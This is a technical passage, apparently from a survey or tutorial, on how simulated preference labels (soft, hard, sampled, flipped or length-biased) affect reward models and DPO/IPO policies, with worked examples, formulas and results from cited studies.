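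Soft labels are more suitable when the aim is to copy the gold reward into another model as accurately as possible. They are also realistic when the human data contain many votes per item. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) compared training on the distribution of votes with training on the majority vote, using three datasets of images and text. Training on the full distribution gave equal or better accuracy on all three and lowered the KL divergence between the models' predictions and people's answers by 32% on average. This is evidence that the majority vote discards useful information, but it doesn't show that a simulated dataset should contain probabilities that no annotator provided.

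Hard labels suit experiments in which labelling errors would be a distraction. An experimenter can also use several kinds of label and see whether the conclusion changes. *ResponseRank* (2025), which introduces a method for learning preference strength, uses one synthetic dataset with hard labels and another with labels drawn from the Bradley-Terry model. A third dataset comes from a drift-diffusion model, in which evidence for the two options accumulates at random until it reaches a threshold. The difference in scores sets the average speed of this process, which produces both a choice and a response time for each comparison.

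### Estimating a soft label from several draws

In a simulation with a known gold reward and link function, $p$ is exact; otherwise, researchers have to estimate it. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) defines a soft preference label as any estimate of the true preference probability, such as the average of several binary labels. Comparing the estimate with 0.5 gives a binary label.

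Kim and colleagues list several sources of such estimates. One can ask an AI judge the same question repeatedly, ask it for a numerical score, read the probabilities it assigns to the two answers, or put a reward model's scores into the Bradley-Terry formula. They used the last method on a public benchmark. For a dataset on allocating phone calls to mothers in a health programme, they asked a judge about each of 9,500 pairs ten times. If the judge picks one option with probability 0.75, the average of ten answers has a standard error of 0.14, so many of these soft labels are rough. The repeated answers also measure how consistent the judge is with itself, which may have little to do with how often people disagree.

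With few draws, a soft label can be as extreme as a hard one. Five draws for AC all favour A 24% of the time, which gives a soft label of exactly 1. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh found a small advantage for training on individual votes when there are few of them. With five votes per image, drawing one in each epoch gave a cross-entropy of 0.560, compared with 0.586 for the vote shares. Individual votes did better in all 12 comparisons across different numbers of votes and ways of presenting them, but each comparison used only five runs, and no difference remained significant after correcting for multiple tests.

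### Drawing once or redrawing every epoch

When training lasts several epochs, an experimenter can draw each label once and keep it, or draw a new one in every epoch. If the label is drawn once, there is a 25% chance that AC gets the wrong label and keeps it throughout training, and a large enough network can eventually memorise it. If the label is redrawn, its average over $E$ epochs has a variance of $p(1-p)/E$, so the training signal approaches the soft label as $E$ grows. After ten epochs, the average label for AC has a standard deviation of 0.14 around 0.75.

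Gheibi and Ghazizadeh measured the effect by keeping each sampled label for different lengths of time during 200 epochs of training:

| New label every | 1 epoch | 5 epochs | 10 epochs | 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on new images | 0.503 | 0.546 | 0.605 | 0.669 |

Even the last column uses four draws per image, so a single permanent draw would probably do worse. These numbers come from one image dataset and one kind of network, trained for far longer than most reward models. The effect should go in the same direction on preference data, but its size may differ.

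Redrawing labels every epoch amounts to collecting more labels. A simulation that redraws the labels on 30,000 pairs over ten epochs uses 300,000 simulated judgements, while a human dataset of 30,000 comparisons contains only 30,000. Studies of label efficiency should therefore draw each label once and keep it. With only one epoch, the two procedures are identical.

### Hard labels in the first scaling study

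Gao and colleagues used hard labels because sampling the labels had given noisier results. They trained their proxies on 90,000 comparisons and kept the other 10,000 for validation.

They measured the distance $d$ between the original and the optimised policy as the square root of the KL divergence. When they picked the response with the highest proxy score out of $n$, the gain in gold reward followed

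$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are positive constants that depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at $d = a/(2b)$ and then falls. For reinforcement learning, $b\log d$ replaces $b\,d$. They chose the formula for picking the best response from data with $n$ up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. Since the labels contained no errors relative to the gold model, wrong labels cannot explain the decline. The proxies went wrong because they had limited size and limited data.

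Gao and colleagues found that more data gave higher gold rewards, but they found no equally simple formula for the effect of dataset size. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxy reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Training for four epochs instead of one made no difference to the gold reward, but using four times as many comparisons raised it substantially. With hard labels, a second epoch repeats the same information.

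Hard labels also left the proxies with miscalibrated probabilities, because a hard label doesn't record the gold model's confidence. After the experiments, Gao and colleagues multiplied each proxy's scores by a constant, chosen to minimise cross-entropy on a validation set with soft labels. For example, if a proxy predicts gaps of 4.4 for AC and 1.2 for BC, dividing by four gives the true gaps of 1.1 and 0.3. If it predicts 4 for both pairs, no single constant can correct both gaps.

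This rescaling does not change which response has the highest score, so it does not affect picking the best of $n$. Gao and colleagues expected little effect on reinforcement learning too, because the scale of the loss does not affect their optimiser's updates. That argument would fail with a KL penalty of fixed strength, since multiplying all the rewards by four changes the best policy in the same way as dividing the penalty by four. However, they set the penalty to zero in most runs.

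### Hard and sampled labels compared at scale

Aouad and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment with both hard and sampled labels to find how the achievable gold reward grows with the number of comparisons. They drew the sampled labels at a temperature of 1, which is a slope of $k = 1$ on the raw gold scores. This produced the 33.6% wrong labels mentioned earlier.

This is a fairly noisy setting. Their prompts come from a collection of human votes on chatbot answers. As a rough comparison, *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) used votes of the same kind and found that labels from an AI judge matched them 68% of the time. If the judge and the voters made independent Gaussian errors of equal size, each would be wrong on about 24% of the pairs. If the judge were perfect, the voters would be wrong on 32%.

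Aouad and colleagues trained ten reward models in each setting, on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They used the same initial weights and the same sequence of pairs for both kinds of label, so only the labels differed. They then used each trained model to select the highest-scoring of $N$ responses, and recorded the average gold reward of the selected responses at the $N$ where that average was highest. They also tested exponential tilting, which makes high-scoring responses more probable instead of always choosing the top one.

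They then fitted the curve $a + b\sqrt{\log M}$ to the results, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation that the curve explains:

| Reward model parameters | Selection method | Hard labels | Sampled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Best of N | 0.992 | 0.951 |
| 0.6 billion | Tilting | 0.991 | 0.947 |
| 1.7 billion | Best of N | 0.989 | 0.963 |
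| 1.7 billion | Tilting | 0.989 | 0.953 |
| 4 billion | Best of N | 0.972 | not tested |
| 4 billion | Tilting | 0.970 | not tested |

This kind of growth slows quickly. On the fitted curve, half the total improvement from 600 to 300,000 comparisons comes by about 10,000. Going from 300,000 to 3 million would add only about 30% of that total improvement.

The curve fits slightly less well with sampled labels, and Aouad and colleagues suggest that more comparisons are needed to average out the noise. Their data clearly rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ for both kinds of label, but do not show whether $\sqrt{\log M}$ fits better than $\log M$ when the labels are sampled. For the 0.6-billion-parameter model with sampled labels, $\log M$ fitted marginally better (0.954 against 0.951 for best of N), but the difference was not significant. With hard labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted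 significantly better for the two larger models.

$R^2$ also doesn't measure the height of the curve, so noisy labels could halve the gain at every dataset size without changing $R^2$. The experiment includes only one nonzero noise level, so it cannot show how the curve changes with the slope.

### What the theorem says about noise

The theory behind the curve covers every fixed slope. Aouad and colleagues model the gold rewards of different responses as independent Gaussian values with standard deviation $s$. Each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability $a$. The policy may move at most a KL divergence of $B$ from its starting point. For hard and sampled labels alike, the expected gain over an average response is at most

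$$s\sqrt{2\min\{B,\ \log(1+2aM)\}}.$$

The part that depends on $M$ comes from counting responses. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2aM$ suit the prompt, and the best of $n$ Gaussian values lies about $s\sqrt{2\log n}$ above the mean. This limit does not depend on the labels, so noise does not affect it, and even a policy with access to the exact gold reward of every compared response could not exceed it.

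The theorem also guarantees that some choice of pairs, starting policy and reward model achieves a gain of at least

$$C\,s\sqrt{\min\{B,\ \log(a\sqrt{2M})\}},$$

provided $a\sqrt{2M}$ is at least 4. With hard labels, $C$ is a fixed positive number. With sampled labels, it depends on $ks$, the standard deviation of the scaled rewards. Noise therefore changes the guaranteed constant but leaves the growth with $\sqrt{\log M}$ intact. As $B$ and $a\sqrt{2M}$ grow without limit, even the difference in the constant disappears, and the guarantee approaches $s\sqrt{2\min\{B,\log(a\sqrt{2M})\}}$ for both kinds of label.

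With very little data, label noise can greatly reduce a policy's expected gain. If the policy picks the labelled winner from one random pair, its expected gain is $0.56s$ with a hard label and $0.36s$ with a sampled label when $ks = 1$.

With more data, the proof removes the noise by comparing each response many times. It takes about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses and compares every pair once. Hard labels then give the complete ranking, and sampled labels let us rank the responses by how often they win. With 300,000 comparisons, there are 774 responses, each compared 773 times. If $ks = 1$, a response three standard deviations above the mean can be located to within about $0.15s$ from its share of wins, which is accurate enough to find one of the best.

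The proof's bound on the lost reward is much looser. When $ks = 1$, the bound falls below one standard deviation only with around $10^{70}$ comparisons, so it cannot help in choosing a dataset size.

In the experiment, each response appeared in only one pair, so the reward model had to average out the noise across similar texts, a step the theorem does not cover. The gold rewards also departed from the Gaussian assumption, with a longer tail of bad responses than of good ones on all four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined. The curve still fitted well, which is evidence that the growth rate does not depend on the exact assumptions, at least at this one level of noise.

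## Adding random flips and other labelling faults

Annotators also make mistakes that don't depend on how close two responses are. They press the wrong button, misread which response is on the left, or click at random to finish sooner. A link function cannot reproduce such mistakes, because its errors disappear as the reward gap grows. Experimenters therefore often add a flip rate $\varepsilon$, the probability that a label is reversed regardless of the reward gap.

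### Combining flips with the link function

Let $F(k\Delta)$ be the probability that the draw favours the first response, where $F$ is the link function. The final label can favour the first response in two ways. Either the draw favours it and no flip occurs, or the draw favours the second response and a flip reverses it. Adding the two probabilities gives

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = (1-\varepsilon)F(k\Delta) + \varepsilon\,(1-F(k\Delta)) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)F(k\Delta).$$

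On a graph, this is the same S-shaped curve squeezed towards the middle. It still passes through one half at a gap of zero, but it now levels off at $\varepsilon$ and $1-\varepsilon$. With 10% flips, at least 10% of the labels are wrong even when one response is far better. In the running example with $k=1$, the probability that A beats D falls from 0.924 to 0.839, while that of B beating C only falls from 0.574 to 0.560.

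The same formula applies to the wrong-label rate. If the link alone gives a rate of $W$, the total is $\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)W$. For the six pairs, 10% flips raise the rate from 24% to 29%. The increase is less than ten points because some flips correct labels that were already wrong. An experimenter who wants 25% wrong labels in total with 10% flips should calibrate the slope so that the link alone gives a rate of $(0.25-0.10)/0.8$, or about 19%.

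Flips also break the rule that the log-odds add up to zero around a triangle of responses. Take three responses with gold rewards of 4, 2 and 0, a slope of 1 and 10% flips. The best response beats the middle one 80% of the time, and the middle one beats the worst equally often. Bradley-Terry scores fitted to these two rates predict that the best beats the worst 94% of the time, but the true rate is 89%. A standard reward model cannot fit all three rates, even with unlimited data.

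In code, the decision to flip a label needs its own random number. If the experimenter stores this number for each pair and flips the label whenever the number is below $\varepsilon$, raising $\varepsilon$ adds new flips and keeps the existing ones.

### What flips cost

The Hoeffding bound on the labels needed to learn an order is proportional to $1/(2p-1)^2$, so $2p-1$ measures the strength of the signal. With flips,

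$$2P-1 = 2\varepsilon + 2(1-2\varepsilon)F - 1 = (1-2\varepsilon)(2F-1).$$

So flips shrink the signal by a factor of $1-2\varepsilon$, and the bound grows by a factor of $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$:

| Flip rate | 5% | 10% | 20% | 25% | 30% | 40% | 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels needed, relative to no flips | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 4 | 6.3 | 25 | 100 |

At a flip rate of 25%, the bound for B against C at $k=1$ rises from 271 labels to 1,082.

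This factor is accurate for close pairs but underestimates the effect of flips on clear ones. If the gap is so large that the link introduces no errors, one label is enough to determine the order when there are no flips. With flips, the learner needs 3 labels to be 95% sure by majority vote at a 10% flip rate, 9 at 25% and 67 at 40%.

Flips do even more damage to estimates of the size of large gaps, because they swamp the few wrong labels that reveal the size. The Fisher information about the gap becomes

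$$\mathcal{I}(\Delta) = \frac{(1-2\varepsilon)^2\,k^2\,p^2(1-p)^2}{P(1-P)},$$

where $p=\sigma(k\Delta)$ is the probability before flipping. The table shows how many labels it takes to estimate a gap with a standard error of 10%:

| Scaled gap kΔ | No flips | 10% flips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 510 | 870 |
| 2.4 | 230 | 650 |
| 4 | 350 | 3,200 |
| 6 | 1,100 | 65,000 |

These figures apply when the learner is given the flip rate. Flips also lower the scaled gap that is easiest to measure, from 2.4 to about 1.8. Very large gaps are therefore a poor use of labels if a simulation with flips is meant to teach a reward model the sizes of gaps.

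### The same error rate with different errors

Two datasets can have the same wrong-label rate but very different errors. Here are three ways to get 20% wrong labels on the six pairs of the running example. The first uses only a low slope, the second reverses 20% of hard labels, and the third combines a high slope with some flips.

| Pair | Gap Δ | k = 1.22, no flips | Hard labels, 20% flips | k = 3, 15% flips |
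|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 0.3 | 41% | 20% | 35% |
| AB | 0.8 | 27% | 20% | 21% |
| AC | 1.1 | 21% | 20% | 17% |
| CD | 1.4 | 15% | 20% | 16% |
| BD | 1.7 | 11% | 20% | 15% |
| AD | 2.5 | 5% | 20% | 15% |
| Average | | 20% | 20% | 20% |

With flips alone, the worst response beats the best more than four times as often as with the low slope. Wrong labels from flips also reverse larger differences in quality on average. The average reward gap in a wrongly labelled pair is 1.3 with flips and 0.9 with the low slope.

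Filtering out the two closest pairs, BC and AB, lowers the share of wrong labels from 20% to 13% in the low-slope dataset but leaves it at 20% in the flipped dataset.

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) found the same pattern in real text. They sampled eight responses to each prompt, grouped them at random into four pairs, and scored them with a gold reward model of 11 billion parameters. They made labels in three ways, by random flips, by drawing from the logistic link, and by adding Gaussian noise to the gold scores. To match the wrong-label rates, they raised each noise setting in steps of 0.01 until the rate on 1,000 examples reached the target. When they removed pairs with small gold gaps, the wrong-label rate fell for the logistic and Gaussian labels but did not change for the flips. Nevertheless,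 policies trained on the unfiltered labels did about equally well with all three kinds of noise at the same rate.

Their published settings don't seem to match their description of the noise. They describe adding Gaussian noise to each score separately, which should make its standard deviation in the gap $\sqrt{2}$ times larger. Matching the logistic labels would then require a standard deviation of about 1.2 times the temperature for each score. The values they list are about 1.7 times the temperature, as expected if the noise were added once to the gap. For example, they pair a temperature of 0.9 with a standard deviation of 1.55 to get 20% wrong labels on summaries. If the gaps are roughly Gaussian, adding noise of that size to each score will give about 25%.

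### A simulated teacher with five faults

Flips are one of several faults that researchers have built into simulated annotators. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, created a benchmark for training simulated robots from preferences, with a "teacher" that compares two short clips of behaviour. Each clip has $H$ steps, and each step has a gold reward $r_t$. The teacher labels a pair in four steps:

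1. **Skip.** If neither clip has a total reward of at least $\delta_{\text{skip}}$, the teacher gives no label and the pair is left out.
2. **Tie.** If the two totals differ by less than $\delta_{\text{equal}}$, the label is 0.5 for each clip.
3. **Draw.** Otherwise, the teacher draws a winner from the Bradley-Terry model with slope $k$. The score of a clip in this step is a weighted total, $\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}r_t$, where the discount $\gamma$ is at most 1.
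4. **Mistake.** The teacher reverses the drawn label with probability $\varepsilon$.

The discount represents a person who mainly remembers the end of a clip. The last step has a weight of 1, the one before it $\gamma$, the one before that $\gamma^2$, and so on. With $\gamma=0.9$ and 50 steps, the last ten steps have 65% of the total weight. Suppose one clip earns a reward of 1 on each of its first 25 steps and nothing afterwards, while another earns 1 on each of its last ten steps and nothing before. Their unweighted totals are 25 and 10, but their weighted totals are 0.7 and 6.5, so the teacher prefers the worse clip.

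Discounting also shrinks the gap. If one clip is better by the same amount at every step, a discount of 0.9 over 50 steps makes the gap about five times smaller. With a finite slope, this has the same effect on that pair as dividing the slope by five. An experimenter who adds a discount without recalibrating the slope therefore gets more random errors as well as more weight on the end of the clip.

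The skip and tie rules need thresholds in units of reward, and reward scales differ between tasks. Lee and colleagues set each threshold to 10% of the current policy's average total reward over a clip of the same length. The thresholds rise as the policy improves, so clips need more reward to avoid a skip and a larger difference in reward to avoid a tie.

They tested the faults one at a time, with ten runs of each, on two walking tasks and two tasks for a robot arm:

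| Teacher | Change from the perfect teacher |
|---|---|
| Oracle | None, always prefers the higher total |
| Stochastic | Slope of 1 |
| Mistake | 10% flips |
| Skip | Skips pairs of poor clips |
| Equal | Declares ties |
| Myopic | Discount of 0.9 |

(The appendix lists a flip rate of 0 for the Mistake teacher, which must be a misprint, since that teacher would be identical to the oracle.)

Two training methods often performed poorly with the Stochastic and Mistake teachers, but did fairly well with the Oracle, Skip and Equal teachers. On the harder walking task, with a four-legged robot, ties and skips gave better results than perfect labels, probably because tie labels keep the scores of nearly equal clips close together, as they do for responses in DPO with ties. In another test on the same task, methods that selected the most uncertain pairs received more tie labels than other methods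 and still trained better robots.

These results do not show whether flips or random draws do more harm per wrong label. With a slope of 1, the error rate varies by task because the reward scales differ, while the Mistake teacher's error rate is 10% on every task.

Kim and Choi (2026) combine all five faults in *To Go Far, Go Together*. They trained two simulated robots to suit 12 or 100 scripted users, each with their own preferred speed and, in some tests, energy use or height. Their teacher has a discount of 0.9, a slope of 12 and a 10% flip rate. The skip and tie thresholds are both 10% of the user's average clip reward. Both rules use the discounted totals, which the 2021 teacher used only to draw the label.

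Some of these faults reduce one another's effects. The tie rule removes the closest pairs, where a random draw is most often wrong. Every remaining pair has a scaled gap of at least $12 \times 0.1 = 1.2$ times the user's average clip reward. If that average is 2, the draw is wrong at most 8% of the time, and much less often for most pairs. Most random errors in such a simulation would therefore come from the flips.

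The faults had little effect on the results. Kim and Choi measured how well each robot satisfied its user, and their method scored higher with faulty labels than with perfect ones in four of eight comparisons. This is weak evidence that faulty labels are harmless, because they trained every reward model until it matched at least 90% of perfect labels on new pairs. The models had therefore overcome most of the noise before policy training began. Each result also comes from only three runs.

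Not all of these faults carry over to text. Gao, Alon and Metzler argue that readers don't usually judge a text by its ending, and that annotators of text usually can't declare ties. The first point is plausible for short answers but less so for long ones. The second depends on the dataset; Chatbot Arena, for example, lets users declare a tie.

### Flips in language-model experiments

Most studies of noisy preferences in language models choose a fixed share of the pairs at random and swap the preferred and rejected responses. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) swapped 10% to 40% of 40,000 pairs from an existing preference collection, and 25% in a larger set of tests with 40,000 or 400,000 pairs.

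This protocol reverses a fixed number of labels, whereas flipping each label independently reverses a random number. The difference is negligible for large datasets. Flipping each of 40,000 labels with probability 25% reverses 10,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 87. With 200 labels, the average is 50 and the standard deviation is 6, so fixing the number makes small experiments easier to compare.

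More importantly, the original labels already contain errors. Gao, Alon and Metzler collected published estimates and concluded that 20 to 40% of the labels in common preference datasets are wrong. If 20% of the original labels are wrong, flipping 25% of all labels at random gives $0.25 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 35\%$ wrong labels. If 30% are wrong initially, flip rates of 10% and 40% give totals of 34% and 46%. A dataset with a reported noise level of 10% can therefore have a third of its labels wrong. Flipping labels from a gold reward model avoids this problem because the starting error rate is known.

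Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, tried to start from clean human and AI labels instead. They chose three datasets in which a program for detecting suspicious labels flagged between 1% and 6%. It flagged 39% and 48% in two others. These figures depend on the model the program uses, and the program may also flag correct labels that the model predicts poorly. The datasets contain ratings of single responses, which they converted to high or low labels by comparing each rating with the average. They then flipped some of the training labels but none of the test labels.

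They also argue that a constant flip rate is unrealistic because people make more mistakes on complex or ambiguous examples. Their noise model gives each example $x$ its own error probability $\rho(x)$. For preference pairs, this means replacing $\varepsilon$ in the combined formula with a separate rate $\varepsilon_i$ for each pair $i$, which might depend on the topic of the prompt or the length of the responses.

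Varying the flip rate can change what a learner can recover even when the average stays the same. Consider three datasets of hard labels with an average flip rate of 20%:

| How the flips are distributed | Correct labels on the noisier prompts | What more labels do there |
|---|---|---|
| 20% on every prompt | 80% | Reveal the correct order |
| 0% on half the prompts, 40% on the other half | 60% | Reveal the correct order, but slowly |
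| 0% on three quarters, 80% on the last quarter | 20% | Strengthen belief in the wrong order |

A constant flip rate below 50% never changes which response wins the majority, but a rate that varies between pairs can. For example, annotators without medical training might consistently prefer a confident wrong answer to a cautious correct one. Uniform flips don't simulate this kind of failure.

### Biases that more labels do not remove

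Experimenters can simulate a consistent bias by adding a term to the reward gap before applying the link function. For a preference for long answers, the formula is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(k\,[\Delta + c\,(\ell_1-\ell_2)]\big),$$

where $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ are the lengths of the responses in words and $c$ is the bonus per word. Suppose responses A, B, C and D have 100, 300, 150 and 400 words, and every extra 100 words is worth 0.5 units of reward to the annotator. With $k=1$, the labels change as follows:

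| Pair | Gold gap | Gap with length bonus | Wrong labels without bonus | Wrong labels with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 0.8 | −0.2 | 31% | 55% |
| AC | 1.1 | 0.85 | 25% | 30% |
| AD | 2.5 | 1.0 | 8% | 27% |
| BC | 0.3 | 1.05 | 43% | 26% |
| BD | 1.7 | 1.2 | 15% | 23% |
| CD | 1.4 | 0.15 | 20% | 46% |
| Average | | | 24% | 35% |

The bias makes the labels for BC more accurate, because the better response is also the longer one. But it reverses the majority for AB, so collecting more labels only makes a learner more certain that B is better. Even with a very high slope, which gives the other five pairs correct labels, AB is always wrong. Random flips at a rate of 21% would produce the same overall share of wrong labels, 35%, but A would still win 61% of its comparisons with B.

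A length bonus is also harder to detect than flips. It adds an amount set by length to each response's score, so the labels still follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, but with a different reward. Their log-odds still add up to zero around every triangle of responses, and a reward model can fit them perfectly. Detecting the bias requires comparing the learned scores with the gold reward or with length.

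Duan and colleagues made such a comparison on test questions where the worse answer was deliberately longer and better formatted. A standard reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.49 with response length, compared with 0.12 for their own method. The standard model therefore favoured length on these questions, but it is unclear how much of that bias came from the training labels, since a network can also develop it by itself. The uniform flips in their noise tests would not create such a bias, because they reverse labels regardless of length.

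One can choose the size of the bonus with the earlier formula for Gaussian errors. If the gold gaps and the differences in length bonus are independent and Gaussian, with standard deviations $s_\Delta$ and $s_b$, hard labels based on their sum are wrong at a rate of $\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan(s_b/s_\Delta)$. When $s_b$ is half of $s_\Delta$, 15% of the labels are wrong. Random Gaussian errors of the same size would give the same rate, but a reward model can average those out over many pairs, unlike the length bonus, which affects every pair in the same way and depends on a feature that is easy to read from the text.

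## What a reward model or policy learns from the labels

With unlimited labels and a network flexible enough to fit any scores, the loss alone determines what a model learns. No real training run meets these conditions, but this ideal case shows how much of the gold reward each loss can recover from each kind of label.

### The best reward model

For sampled and soft labels, the expected loss on a pair is lowest when the predicted preference probability equals $p$. A Bradley-Terry reward model with scores $\hat r$ predicts $\sigma(\hat r(x,y_1)-\hat r(x,y_2))$, while the simulated labels follow $\sigma(k\Delta)$. The two are equal when

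$$\hat r(x,y_1)-\hat r(x,y_2) = k\Delta.$$

The model therefore learns the gold reward multiplied by $k$, plus an arbitrary constant for each prompt. At $k=3$, the learned gap between A and C is 3.3 instead of 1.1. To compare learned gaps with gold gaps, an experimenter first has to divide the learned ones by $k$.

Estimates of large reward gaps are the last to become accurate. Sun and colleagues show that a small error in the predicted probability $p$ produces an error about $1/(p(1-p))$ times as large in the reward gap. This factor is 5.3 for AC at $k=1$ and about 400 for a scaled gap of 6. They conclude that comparisons should be between responses with fairly similar rewards.

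### The best DPO policy

DPO predicts a probability of $\sigma(\beta g)$, where $g$ is the log-ratio gap, so its best policy has

$$g = \frac{k\Delta}{\beta}, \qquad \pi(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{k\,r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

In the usual RLHF problem, with gold reward $r$ and a KL penalty of strength $\lambda$, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\lambda)$. DPO on simulated labels therefore solves that problem with $\lambda = \beta/k$, so a steeper labelling slope $k$ acts like a weaker penalty on leaving the reference model. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) derives the same relation from annotator noise. Its $\beta$ is the penalty strength divided by the spread of the noise, and the labels determine only this ratio.

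Suppose the reference model writes A, B, C and D equally often and $\beta=1$. These are the probabilities under the best policy:

| Labelling slope | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 54% | 24% | 18% | 4% |
| k = 3 | 89% | 8% | 3% | 0.05% |

In practice, $\beta$ is often closer to 0.1, which makes the log-ratio gaps much larger. The next table also includes the effect of flipping each label with probability $\varepsilon = 0.1$. This changes the label probability to $P = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\sigma(k\Delta)$ and the best log-ratio gap to $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{P}{1-P}$.

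| Pair | Reward gap Δ | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 1, 10% flips | k = 3, 10% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC | 1.1 | 11 | 33 | 8.5 | 19 |
| AD | 2.5 | 25 | 75 | 16.5 | 22 |

A log-ratio gap of 11 multiplies the reference model's odds of A against C by about 60,000. These odds compare whole responses, so the change per token is small. If the responses are 200 tokens long, the gap averages 0.055 per token.

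Flips distort the learned gaps most where the slope is steep. Since $P$ cannot exceed $1-\varepsilon$, the log-ratio gap cannot exceed $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, which is 22 here. At $k=3$, AC and AD are both close to this limit, so AD's learned gap is only 1.1 times AC's, although its gold gap is 2.3 times as large. These figures treat each pair separately. A policy that learns all six pairs together cannot fit them all exactly, because the log-odds no longer add up to zero around each triangle.

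The reward-model route leads to the same policy, because the reward model learns $k\,r$ and maximising it with a penalty of $\beta$ again gives $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(k\,r/\beta)$. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2024), Azar, Rowland and colleagues prove that the two routes agree even when the preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, as long as the best-fitting scores are finite.

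The equivalence is incomplete, however, because the DPO loss depends only on responses that appear in the data. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) shows that a policy can minimise this loss while giving all other responses any probabilities. If the pairs include only A, B and C, the loss fixes the ratios between their probabilities, but D can have a probability of 1% or 99%. The penalty in the RLHF problem covers every response the policy might write, including D. Under DPO, D's probability therefore depends on how the network generalises.

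### Hard labels leave the size undetermined

With hard labels, the logistic loss has no finite optimum when the model can fit every label. Wills and colleagues give the general rule that the best prediction under this loss is the log-odds of the preference probability $p$, which is infinite when $p=1$.

Something other than the labels then sets the size of the gaps. Consider gradient descent on a single predicted gap $s$ that starts at zero, with a small constant step size. The gap grows at a rate of $\sigma(-s)$, which gives

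$$s + e^s = t + 1$$

after a training time of $t$. For large $t$, the gap is roughly $\log t$. Going from 5 to 10 takes about 145 times as long as reaching 5, so a training run that stops at 5 may look finished. Regularisation also produces a finite gap. Adding a penalty of $0.005\,s^2$ to the loss gives $s \approx 3.4$ for every pair fitted separately, whether the gold gap is 0.3 or 2.5.

Azar and colleagues show that if people always prefer one response to another, the optimal DPO policy gives the losing response a probability of zero, whatever the value of $\beta$, the coefficient that should keep the policy near the reference model.

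The same can happen when the true preference is uncertain but there are few labels. At $k=1$, A has a 75% chance of beating C, yet three sampled labels all favour A 42% of the time. With the usual single label per pair, every observed preference is 0 or 1, so a policy that can memorise each pair fits sampled labels as if they were hard labels, including the wrong ones. The optimum of $k\Delta/\beta$ matters only when the model has to average conflicting labels across similar pairs.

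Azar and colleagues tested this with three responses and one label for each pair, all consistent with a single ranking. They trained a policy with three adjustable numbers, one per response, for 18,000 steps and repeated this ten times. DPO put nearly all the probability on the top response for every coefficient they tried. They also report that DPO reduces the probability of a response that never wins to zero, but the dataset they print for that test does not include that response, so the DPO loss could not have moved it.

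They suggest that training a separate reward model is safer because reward models usually underfit. Fitting 0-or-1 preferences exactly would require infinite scores, but regularisation keeps the actual scores moderate, so the KL penalty is weighed against a finite reward. DPO trains no separate reward model, though early stopping also limits how far the policy moves. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) likewise argues that doing without a reward model removes an important source of regularisation.

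### IPO sets a limit on the gap

Azar and colleagues propose identity preference optimisation (IPO), which maximises the policy's average probability of winning a comparison minus $\tau$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. A win probability can't exceed 1, so the penalty always retains some influence. The loss on a labelled pair is

$$\Big(g_\theta - \frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2,$$

where $g_\theta$ is the log-ratio gap between the preferred response and the other one. (Azar and colleagues also multiply it by $\tau$, which does not change the optimum.)

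For a single pair, take the gap in the direction of the first response. A label for that response sets a target of $+\frac{1}{2\tau}$, and a label for the second sets a target of $-\frac{1}{2\tau}$. The number with the smallest average squared distance from a set of targets is their mean, so the optimum is

$$g = p\cdot\frac{1}{2\tau} - (1-p)\cdot\frac{1}{2\tau} = \frac{2p-1}{2\tau}.$$

For AC at $k=1$ and $\tau=0.1$, this is $0.5/0.2 = 2.5$. Flips at a rate of 10% multiply it by exactly 0.8, which gives 2.0. Here are the optima for pairs fitted separately, without flips:

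| Labels | DPO (β = 0.1), AC | DPO, AD | IPO (τ = 0.1), AC | IPO, AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled, k = 1 | 11 | 25 | 2.5 | 4.2 |
| Sampled, k = 3 | 33 | 75 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| Hard | no limit | no limit | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The coefficients $\tau$ and $\beta$ are on different scales, since $\tau$ weighs the divergence against a win probability and $\beta$ weighs it against a reward, so the useful comparison is how the gaps change. With hard labels, IPO's gap stays finite, and $\tau$ sets its size. If the reference model writes both responses equally often, the winner ends up with 99.3% of the pair's probability at $\tau=0.1$ and 62% at $\tau=1$.

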